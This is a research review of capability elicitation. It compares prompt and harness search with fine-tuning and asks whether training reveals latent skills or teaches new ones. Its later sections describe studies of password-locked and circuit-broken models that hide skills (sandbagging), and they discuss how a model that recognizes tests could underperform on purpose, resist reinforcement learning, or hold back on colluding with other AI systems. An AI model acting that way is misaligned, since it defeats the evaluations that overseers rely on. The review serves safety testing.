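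If the gains from prompts and training were separate, adding them would give scores of 48.8% on CodeIO and 27.2% on HoVer-hard. The alternating method scores below both sums, so the gains probably overlap. Its prompts and weights also depend on each other. In a separate test on CodeIO, the method's weights scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it. Weights from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1% with no special prompt, and a GEPA search afterwards raised that to 39.3%.

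In mathematics, changing the weights produced nearly all of the improvement, raising accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. That run started from a different model because Qwen3-8B was already too good at the problems. The researchers had fine-tuned the replacement themselves, and it followed instructions less reliably, which may be why better prompts helped it so little.

Prompt search can also help training get started. In one path-finding puzzle, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. Reinforcement learning alone had no successes to reward, so rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With GEPA's prompt search added, rewards appeared at around step 50, because written feedback could show where a path went wrong even when every attempt had failed. The model solved only a few problems with the early prompts, but training could build on those.

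### Harness search against training

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared training with search over whole harnesses in *WHALE*. They used a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights for search questions and competition mathematics, and one with 4 billion for chess puzzles. They trained the model by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts. They ran the search using Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the code. The rules let a chess harness change how it showed the board or handled errors, but not choose moves.

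| Procedure | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness search | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Training | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompt search and training in alternation | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Harness search and training in alternation | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

These figures are accuracies averaged over eight attempts per question, not gains. The 0.4% in mathematics is two correct answers in 480 attempts.

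On search questions, harness search matched training's best result using 30,720 rollouts, 5.79% of the 530,432 that training used. Much of this difference came from the original harness, which gave the model two turns and returned a single passage of at most 200 tokens. One question was where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. The first passage named him but not his birthplace, and the model ran out of turns while searching again. It failed all eight attempts. With the alternating method's weights and its harness, which allowed four turns, the model found the answer, Sonnac, every time.

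Harness search raised the share of runs that retrieved a passage containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while training raised it only modestly. Training did more to improve how the model used those passages. When a retrieved passage contained the answer, the trained model gave the answer up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 57% for the original weights in a better harness. The two methods reached the same total by improving different steps, which helps to explain why combining them added 10 points.

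The 5.79% covers only the small model's rollouts and leaves out 40 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.7 read logs and wrote harnesses. A rollout from a model with 2 billion weights is cheap, so the saving in money could be much smaller than the saving in rollouts.

Response length largely explains the mathematics result. The test cut off responses at 8,192 tokens, and 96% of the original model's responses hit that limit. A harness could prompt the model for shorter answers or add a step to recover a final answer, but it couldn't raise the limit, and the model kept writing too much. Training the model to imitate only successful attempts, which had to finish within the limit, cut the share of truncated responses to 31%. The original weights might have solved many more problems with a higher limit.

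According to Kim and colleagues, a small weight update then made the same harness search effective. After the first round of training, 4,608 rollouts of harness search raised the number of responses with a readable final answer from 4 to 21 out of 480 (0.83% to 4.38%). On the untrained model, ten times as many rollouts had raised it from 0 to 3 out of 480 (0.63%). These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. The update was small only compared with the full training run. It took about 86,000 rollouts, covering 0.6 passes through the training problems with eight attempts at each.

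The final scores are better evidence that the two methods complement each other, since alternating them beat training alone by 9.4 points in mathematics. But the order and timing mattered a lot. When Kim and colleagues finished all the training before running the full harness search, they got 15.6%, one more correct attempt out of 480 than training alone. They think long training fits the weights too closely to the original harness, and long search fits the harness too closely to its 256 practice problems. Alternating with shorter rounds of training raised the score further, to 28.3%.

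Kim and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which inflates all the results somewhat. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, so the ranking of methods is less certain there than on the 700 search questions.

### From a hundred labels to twenty thousand

The better method can depend on how much labeled data a user has. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compilation*, tested this on small models that answer questions about images. GPT-5.5 wrote harness code for the frozen model and revised it after reading records of the model's mistakes, and a separate set of questions determined which version to keep. With 100 labeled questions in total, the harness did better on all three tasks than a LoRA trained on the correct answers.

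| Task | Original model | LoRA on answers | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, facts about things in photos | 18.0 | 23.3 | 33.6 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 72.7 | 81.1 | 84.7 |
| SlideVQA, slide decks | 44.7 | 47.3 | 54.7 |

The harnesses had resources that the LoRAs didn't. For a photo of a pizza, the InfoSeek harness could supply a card of facts that GPT-5.5 had written about pizza, and the model only had to find the country of origin on it. When Fan and colleagues trained the model on records of GPT-5.5 using the same cards, it scored 35.3, slightly above the harness. The untrained model scored 30.2 in the program that gave it access to the cards. So most of the harness's lead over the answer-only LoRA on InfoSeek probably comes from the cards rather than from using 100 labels more efficiently.

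Training on 450 such records taught the model to look up the cards and then answer, which it did on 5,996 of 6,000 test questions. A programmer could have written this routine in a few lines, so the choice between search and training here was mostly about where to store the same procedure.

With more labels, a LoRA could overtake the harness on some tasks but not all. In BLINK's reflectance test, the model judges which of two marked points in a photo has the darker surface. A harness built with 89 practice questions scored 64.9%.

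| Labels used to train the LoRA | Reflectance score |
|---|---|
| 44 | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 64.2% |
| 5,000 | 72.4% |
| 20,000 | about 81% |

The test has only 134 questions, so the crossing point could lie well below or above 1,000 labels. On SlideVQA, a LoRA trained on all 10,617 available labels scored 56.6, while a harness built with 450 labels scored 58.1. That harness uses a separate program to select the relevant slides, while the LoRA had to learn to select them from answers alone.

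A harness built for the original model can lower a retrained model's score. When Fan and colleagues put the model trained on 20,000 labels into the old harnesses, its reflectance score fell from about 81% to 66.4%. A drop of roughly this size would be expected if the harnesses rarely called the model. In one build where Fan and colleagues counted the calls, code answered about 92% of the questions without the model. If code is right on 65% of those and the retrained model is right on 81% of the rest, the overall score is 66%. A new harness for the retrained model scored 82.1%, mainly because GPT-5.5 removed most of the code that had overridden the model's answers.

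On other tasks, the harness stayed useful after training. On SlideVQA, a model trained on 1,300 labels scored 53.2 alone and 63.7 in the old harness, more than training or the harness achieved separately. On DocVQA, the old harness raised a trained model's score by 1.8 points.

### Examples in the prompt or in the weights

The same labeled examples can also go directly into the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) compared this with LoRA on translation from English into Efik, a Nigerian language that was rare in the models' training text. The study used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, and a pool of 1,012 translated sentences. For each new sentence, a keyword search picked the most similar examples from the pool. The scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference translation.

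| Training | No examples | 5 examples | 25 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| LoRA on 250 sentences | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| LoRA on all 1,012 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

With 25 examples in the prompt, the frozen model did slightly better than the model trained with LoRA on the whole pool of examples. The prompt method also needs the whole pool, since it has to search it for good examples for every sentence. Combining the methods gave the best score, but with 250 examples in the prompt, training added only 0.8 points. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Ibibio, another Nigerian language.

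Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always help. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found only small gains for Llama 3.3 70B on a standard translation benchmark. They attribute this to how much of the task the model had already learned. Examples in a familiar language mostly repeat what a model knows, unlike examples of Efik, which give it words and constructions it lacks. On a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a smaller Llama model stopped improving at around 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in one prompt. Worked solutions to graduate-level science questions helped the 70B model only up to four examples. The researchers didn't fine-tune either model, so their results don't show whether training would have improved performance further.

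These studies trained only models that are small by current standards. The largest is Qwen3-32B, which the Fast-Slow Training paper used on HoVer-hard. It started at 2.6%, the same score as the model with 8 billion weights, and reached 21.0% with reinforcement learning and 22.3% with the alternating method. The paper doesn't report a score for prompt search alone at that size. Lu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 up to 1,000 examples but fine-tuned neither, and they point out that users usually can't fine-tune large commercial models.

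No published study seems to compare thorough search with serious training on the same frontier model. The small-model results could understate or overstate how well search would do against training on such a model. A stronger model may follow a complicated prompt better, which would favor search, but it may also make fewer of the format and length errors that search is good at fixing.

### When search wins and when training wins

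Knowing why the model fails is the most useful guide to choosing between search and training. If the model never receives the right passage, or answers in a form the scorer can't read, a better prompt or harness may fix the problem within a few thousand rollouts. If it has everything it needs and still gets the answer wrong, training is more promising. On the reflectance test, the model seems to lack the skill. Two quite different kinds of search, the harness and a vote over nine written-out attempts by the original model, both scored 64.9%, while training reached about 81%.

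Fixing a format problem can still require training if the model doesn't follow instructions. The 2-billion-weight model in the mathematics test needed to write less, but none of the harnesses that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote got it to.

A short trial can show whether prompt search is likely to work. Gao and colleagues ran a separate prompt search on each of ten AIME problems and found that the improvement was larger when the candidate prompts varied more in their true success rates. If a dozen varied prompts all score about the same after accounting for sampling noise, a hundred more of the same kind probably won't help, though a new tool or a different harness still might.

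Search has an advantage over training when there is little data because it makes far fewer choices, but it can still pick the wrong candidate. One of Fan and colleagues' InfoSeek builds used 50 questions to choose between versions and replaced a harness that scored 26.8 on the full test with one that scored 25.9.

Extra labels generally help training more than search, because training can keep adjusting the weights after search has found the best available prompt. The number of labels training needs to outperform search varies by task. It was around 1,000 on reflectance, while more than 10,000 were not enough on SlideVQA.

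Drawing many samples requires a verifier every time someone uses the model, while training and prompt search need one only during preparation.

Reinforcement learning gets little signal when every attempt fails, but written feedback can still guide a prompt search, as it did on the path-finding puzzle. Both methods get a noisier signal when a language model assigns the score. On medical questions graded that way, reinforcement learning needed 1.2 to 1.7 times as many steps as Fast-Slow Training to reach the same score, compared with three times as many on CodeIO and HoVer-hard.

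Cost depends on how often people will use the result. Let T and S be the one-time costs of training and search, and t and s the cost of each request afterwards. If training costs more to set up but less to use, it becomes cheaper overall after

N = (T − S) / (s − t)

requests. Suppose training costs $50, preparing a prompt method costs $5, and the prompt then adds 250 examples of 80 tokens each to every request. At 10 cents per million tokens, those examples cost 0.2 cents per request, and training pays for itself after 22,500 requests. A researcher running one evaluation would never reach that number, but a popular translation service might pass it within an hour.

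Search doesn't always make each request more expensive. On InfoSeek, a harness from Fan and colleagues scored 37.3 while having the model write about 6 tokens per question. Sampling five reasoned answers and voting took 1,120 tokens and scored 24.6. These counts leave out the text and images the model read and the work done by other tools. Using GPT-5.5 to help build a harness cost between 30 cents and $7. Training the LoRA on 20,000 reflectance labels took a little over two hours on one graphics card. Anyone who had to pay people to label the photos would probably spend far more on labels than on computing.

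Training can also make a model less useful for other tasks, whereas a user can remove a prompt at any time. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model in *Learning, Fast and Slow* could no longer learn HoVer-hard. Its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps of training on that task and stayed there. A model trained on the same mathematics problems with Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer-hard almost as well as the original model did.

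## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

When fine-tuning raises a score more than search does, the original model may already have had the skill and the search may have missed the prompt for it, or the training may have taught the skill. The final score looks the same in both cases, so testers may underestimate what the frozen model can do if they only try prompts, or overestimate it if they train. Testers still often train, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself as one of two common elicitation methods, alongside prompting.

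*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would on a test of translating single words, or a harness containing the answers would on any test.

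By this definition, a model doesn't possess a skill that only training can bring out, even if a tiny change to the weights is enough. "Latent" is a better word for such a skill, because nearly all of it is in the weights but prompts may not bring it out. The limits that Petrov and colleagues found for prefixes are one reason prompts could fail.

### Skills hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model, so there is nothing to check an elicitation method against. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured what each model could do with the password, then tried to recover the same performance without it.

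Most of these models had about 7 billion weights. On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole solution.

One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered skill must have been there before. When programming and mathematics were both hidden in one model, training on examples of one also brought back the other, which supports the same conclusion.

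Recovery depended on good demonstrations. After training on answers from an older Llama model with 7 billion weights, the model scored higher than the Llama model but often far lower than it did with the password, however many answers the researchers used. When the task was to explain bugs, even training on the reference explanations wasn't enough to recover the skill, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Explanations written by a model with the full skill worked much better.

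Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognize good answers but no demonstrations. One method sampled 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. It recovered most of the programming skill but did poorly in mathematics when the model with the hidden skill imitated one so weak that it rarely answered correctly. There was essentially nothing to reward when the model produced random tokens.

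### What later tests found

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) added a hiding method called circuit-breaking that resists elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques such as giving solved examples or prefilling the start of the answer still recovered the skill under both hiding methods. Steering, which pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill hidden by circuit-breaking. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

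Newer measurements make that advice look less safe. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on Mistral models with skills hidden in the same two ways. "Sandbagging" means performing below one's real ability. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
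|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

A tester who had only fine-tuned the password-locked instruct model would have reported about 20%, whereas five examples in the prompt gave 51%. Fine-tuning results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 17 points on the password-locked models. These results are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a single demonstration was often enough. Multiple choice was also their hardest case, which may explain part of the difference, and the training settings may explain the rest. No method in the table performed best on all four models.

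*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a way of changing a model's activations while it runs, with the weights frozen. On three password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap between the models' scores without and with the password. Similar but random changes closed almost none of the gap. The method also restored hidden programming skill in three models, so earlier attempts at steering may have failed because of the particular technique they used. But those three models had ordinary password locks, so the result doesn't overturn the finding about code and circuit-breaking. A user who can only send text to a model also can't use this method.

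### When training recovers more than was hidden

A method that fully restores a hidden skill can also teach the model something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of them with hidden skills, and another team try to find those two. Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on one correct solution, written by Claude Opus 4, raised both models to at least the level they reached with the password, on every test where they had been underperforming.

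One of them, called Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. The password raised its score there by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 points of the gain came from something other than the hidden skill. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about the puzzles, or it may have fixed a weakness Oak had before anyone hid the skill. Part of the gain could also be luck, because the procedure kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation.

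Models with nothing hidden improved as well. One gained 10 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it of hiding ability. An unmodified Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after a single demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had been shown, even if it had no hidden skill.

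This can be tested more cleanly with facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, retrained them on some of the forgotten facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. Accuracy on the untrained facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining data didn't contain those facts, so they must have survived in the weights.

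This design doesn't carry over easily to skills. Practice on some multiplication problems can teach a model to do others, so success on new problems could mean either that fine-tuning revealed the skill or that it taught it. To show that the model already had the skill, researchers need a limit on how much the training could have added.

### Does artificial hiding resemble natural failure?

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that results from password-locked models apply to natural failures. A password lock may be a simple switch inside the model, while a natural failure can depend on context in complicated ways. They also trained the hidden skill into the model shortly before hiding it, which may make it easier to elicit than a skill learned incidentally from ordinary text. In two of their four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's bad answers slightly raised accuracy,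 so these locks are fairly easy to remove.

They tested part of this worry on very small models. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. The difference is modest, though the task, applying chains of simple functions to digits, was artificial.

For facts, by contrast, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from the original training is harder to remove than knowledge added later by fine-tuning. Tests on recently added knowledge may therefore overstate how well hiding works.

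Many natural failures are also much simpler than a password lock. A bare template was enough to fix GPT-3's failed translations from French, and one demonstration would probably fix a failure like that too. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about whether it is being tested might resist elicitation. It could do badly on purpose during reinforcement learning, leaving no good answers to reward. None of the locked models did this, so their quick recovery is little evidence of how a model that did would respond to training.

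### How little training is enough

If a change to the weights is too small to contain a whole skill, at least part of the skill must already have been in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) applies this idea by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap.

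If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a method that reaches 60% closes half the gap. It has not necessarily brought out half of the model's hidden ability, because full fine-tuning may have taught the model part of the difference. Still, if a method trains only 100 parameters of 16 bits each, those parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as a prompt of 100 tokens.

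In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters. Their 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, control small adjustments throughout a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%, possibly because it also trains them to encode the wording of the example solutions.

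The starting figure may be too low, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in a different setup elsewhere in the paper. Better instructions might therefore have produced most of the improvement without training. Harder tests give stronger evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full training, which reached 55.2%.

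A 26-byte update can't hold much mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed the style, for instance by making answers longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters for the same result. Finding such a small update still took 90,000 attempts in the GSM8K runs, which made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass.

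Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compare prompts, training examples and trained parameters by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. The model's existing weights don't count toward that length, but any prompt, compressed training data or newly trained parameters do. Nobody can compute the shortest such program, so every measured length is an upper bound on the minimum.

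A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models in the study had scored above 29.6% without help. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, or 275 times as many. The accuracy of SmolLM3, a smaller model, didn't level off until about 50 billion bits, but that figure is roughly the size of all its weights and may be a very loose bound.

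A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a skill while the last few points of performance take far more, so fine-tuning on a single task can both reveal and teach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say at what length revealing becomes teaching, because they see no principled way to choose it.

### Measuring what training adds

The size of an update says how much training could have stored, not how much it did store. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of the useful information that a model takes in from its training examples:

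EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct answer, so it is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.1 bits at about 93%. The sum of the ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to send all the training answers to someone who has the same starting model and trains it on the answers as they arrive. Subtracting n × L removes the bits that would still be needed even with the finished model.

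Take two invented models that start at 50% on yes-or-no questions and train on the same 1,000 examples. Model A can already do the task but doesn't know that this is what the questions call for. Its losses are 1 bit, then 0.2, then 0.1 for each of the other 998 examples, or 101 bits in all. Its final loss on new questions is 0.1, so

EDL = 101 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 bit

Model B has to learn the task. Its loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.1 over the 1,000 examples, which adds up to about 550 bits. Its final loss is also 0.1, so its EDL is about 450 bits. An accuracy test before and after training would find no difference between the models. If the answers were random, neither model could learn anything useful, so the loss would stay at 1 bit and the EDL would be about zero.

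The two models also behave differently as the amount of training data grows. The table gives EDL divided by the number of examples.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 bits | 0.005 bits |

Model A gains the most from its first examples, and each later one adds less. Model B gains little from its first ten examples because they hardly improve its answers to new questions. Its gain per example rises as what it learns starts to help with a wider range of questions, then falls once there is little left to learn. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in the gain per example as a sign that fine-tuning is revealing a capability, and an initial rise as a sign that it is teaching one.

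*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that the two patterns appear in real models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It also reports that reaching similar performance takes orders of magnitude less information when fine-tuning reveals a capability than when it teaches one. The best evidence is an intervention by Donoway and colleagues, who first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation. This changed a task from the teaching pattern to the revealing pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

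A different learning rate can change the EDL, so comparisons need the same training method throughout. Learning the answer format also causes a quick early gain that can look like revealing a capability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and would need more work before it could apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the disagreement about new abilities lies.

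### What a result says about the original weights

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A prompt that doesn't supply the skill works on new questions | The frozen model possesses the skill |
| A search over prompts fails | That search didn't find a working prompt |
| One demonstration or a tiny update works on varied new problems | Most of the skill was latent, though perhaps no prompt reaches it |
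| Training on some facts restores unrelated ones | The weights still held those facts |
| Training on thousands of examples works | The model can reach this score after training, and may have lacked the skill before |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations fails | The skill may be absent, if the same method has worked on similar models with hidden skills |
| Reinforcement learning fails because no attempt succeeded | Very little, since there was nothing to reward |

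Failed fine-tuning is more informative than a failed prompt search when the demonstrations are correct, the model can imitate them and several runs agree. The erratic results on the Mistral models show why a single run isn't enough. Even when several runs agree, the conclusion about the skill holds only for that amount of training, and someone with more data might get further.

When nobody has measured the EDL, a training curve can help show whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it. On the reflectance test, Fan and colleagues' LoRA was still improving between 5,000 and 20,000 labels. A latent skill should have appeared much earlier, so unless the training was inefficient, the model learned something from those labels that its original weights didn't contain.

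## What this means for evaluating capabilities

A developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to know that the model can't do something, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own. A low score isn't enough to show this, because other people will try other prompts and build better harnesses, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. To rule an ability out, a tester has to estimate how much this further work would raise the score.

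Josh Clymer's early 2025 post for Redwood Research treats a capability evaluation as a way to produce such an upper bound. The tester chooses what to limit in real use, such as the number of backdoors (deliberately hidden security flaws) a model puts into a company's code in a month, and builds test tasks that resemble the real ones. The tester then gets the best possible performance from the model on those tasks and uses the results to estimate how much harm could occur in real use. If the elicitation falls well short of the model's best performance, the estimate is too low, even if the other steps are done carefully.

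### What people could extract and what the model might do

Clymer uses "human-bounding elicitation" to mean estimating how much a person could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or training it. "Generalization-bounding elicitation" means estimating what the model might do in real use without anyone trying to elicit it, when its ordinary inputs trigger behavior that the test did not.

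For the human bound, a red team acts as the attackers, and the argument depends on how the two groups compare in labor and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better prompting method, both groups can read about it. In the earlier notation, the red team estimates C(w) for the attackers' budget and search space, which may be much larger than those of an ordinary test.

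No red team can try everything that later researchers will try on the model. If the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for years of such improvements before release.

Hiring more people has little effect on the generalization bound. If a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, a hundred contractors may all get the same low score. Whether that score reflects what the model can do depends on why the model failed.

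### What makes a failed test informative

Testers who rely on prompting usually start from a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Clymer's argument for this method first lists reasons the model might perform below its ability. For example, it might be reluctant to cause harm, or it might imitate what a typical person would write when a better approach exists. Training for helpfulness should remove habits that show up on many tasks. If the training includes some harmful requests, a reluctance to cause harm will show up and the training can correct it.

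A model could sandbag only on a few strategically important tests and might never do so during training, so testers need separate evidence that it isn't sandbagging. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can come up with this strategy, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while solving hard ones.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This supports an upper bound on the model's capability if the model also holds back on the training tasks, holding back lowers its reward, and the training then removes the behavior. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training. A model that holds back only on collusion with other AI systems will keep doing so if that task is not one of those five.

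Even with the right tasks in the training set, training on demonstrations can fail. A model may distinguish the demonstrations from its own outputs, copy them during training, and still deliberately underperform when it generates its own answers. Human demonstrations can also teach a worse strategy than the model would have used. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the humans might have made the agents worse.

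Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but a sandbagging model could still defeat it by never producing a successful attempt to reward. Clymer thinks testers could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to use and checking that it attempts it.

Some of the post's premises are out of date. Clymer didn't think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging, and concluded that prompting a helpful-only model would probably be enough. Developers now have to justify the assumption that their models can't sandbag in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a separate case that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that those capabilities are stronger, and that models recognize evaluations more often, than the company believes.

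Clymer also described language models as generally below human level. Where a model outperforms the available experts, nobody can write the demonstrations needed for fine-tuning, and human graders may not recognize the model's best work. Automatic verifiers avoid part of this problem, but only some tasks have them.

A third premise is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few training examples should be enough to teach it. The first experiments on password-locked models supported this, but the erratic fine-tuning results on the locked Mistral models make it less certain.

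### How much models have gained after training

Past improvements give some idea of how large a margin to allow. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's main training: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training.

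One review compared techniques tested on different tasks by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with some technique. If it would need ten times as much training compute to reach 55% without the technique, the gain is 10. Epoch AI, a research group that published a summary of the study, reports that some techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of pretraining for every technique in the review, and often below 0.1%, though Epoch AI notes that a few made each request up to about 100 times as expensive.

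These figures are hard to turn into a safety margin. A technique that gives a factor of 10 on mathematics may give no improvement on a hacking task. The factors don't simply multiply either, because two techniques that fix the same errors help little more together than one does alone.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the gains from post-training on 195 tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. The base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them in a basic harness. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30% in the same harness. That increase was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

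METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score only to 38%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. Two open-source agents using the same model did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness. METR concluded that testers should at least train a model to follow instructions before evaluating it. It also tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get.

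The first part of that conclusion is the safer one, although 5% may be too low because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. METR may also have underestimated the later gain, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques. When METR tested the first o1 models, which OpenAI released later in 2024, a little work on the harness raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR said that, in the time it had, it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

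In a newer comparison, METR (2026) tested whether models do better in harnesses built by their own developers. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models' time horizons in METR's general-purpose harnesses. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Code beat METR's harnesses in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

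This fits the evidence on coding harnesses, where switching between finished products usually made little difference. Developers also designed these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's preliminary results also suggested that each model scored better with a different one of METR's own harnesses, so testing only one could still have produced a low score.

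Outsiders sometimes find capabilities that professional testers miss. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, let anyone enter an AI system in two hacking competitions. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. The prizes totaled $7,500, so contests like these are a cheap way to look for an elicitation gap, but these two didn't measure one because they didn't compare outside and in-house teams using the same model.

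The evidence doesn't support a single multiplier that testers could apply to every model. The gain from more elicitation tends to be small when the model can already follow instructions and has a working harness, but it can be very large when something basic is missing, as with the two settings that tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### How evaluators and developers elicit

The guidelines from METR (2024) focus on reading failures and deciding which ones more work would fix. Testers start with the best available harness and tools and a model trained in basic instruction following and tool use. They improve the setup on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. The guidelines divide failures as follows.

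| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and let remaining failures stand |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Let it stand after a serious attempt to fix it on the practice tasks |

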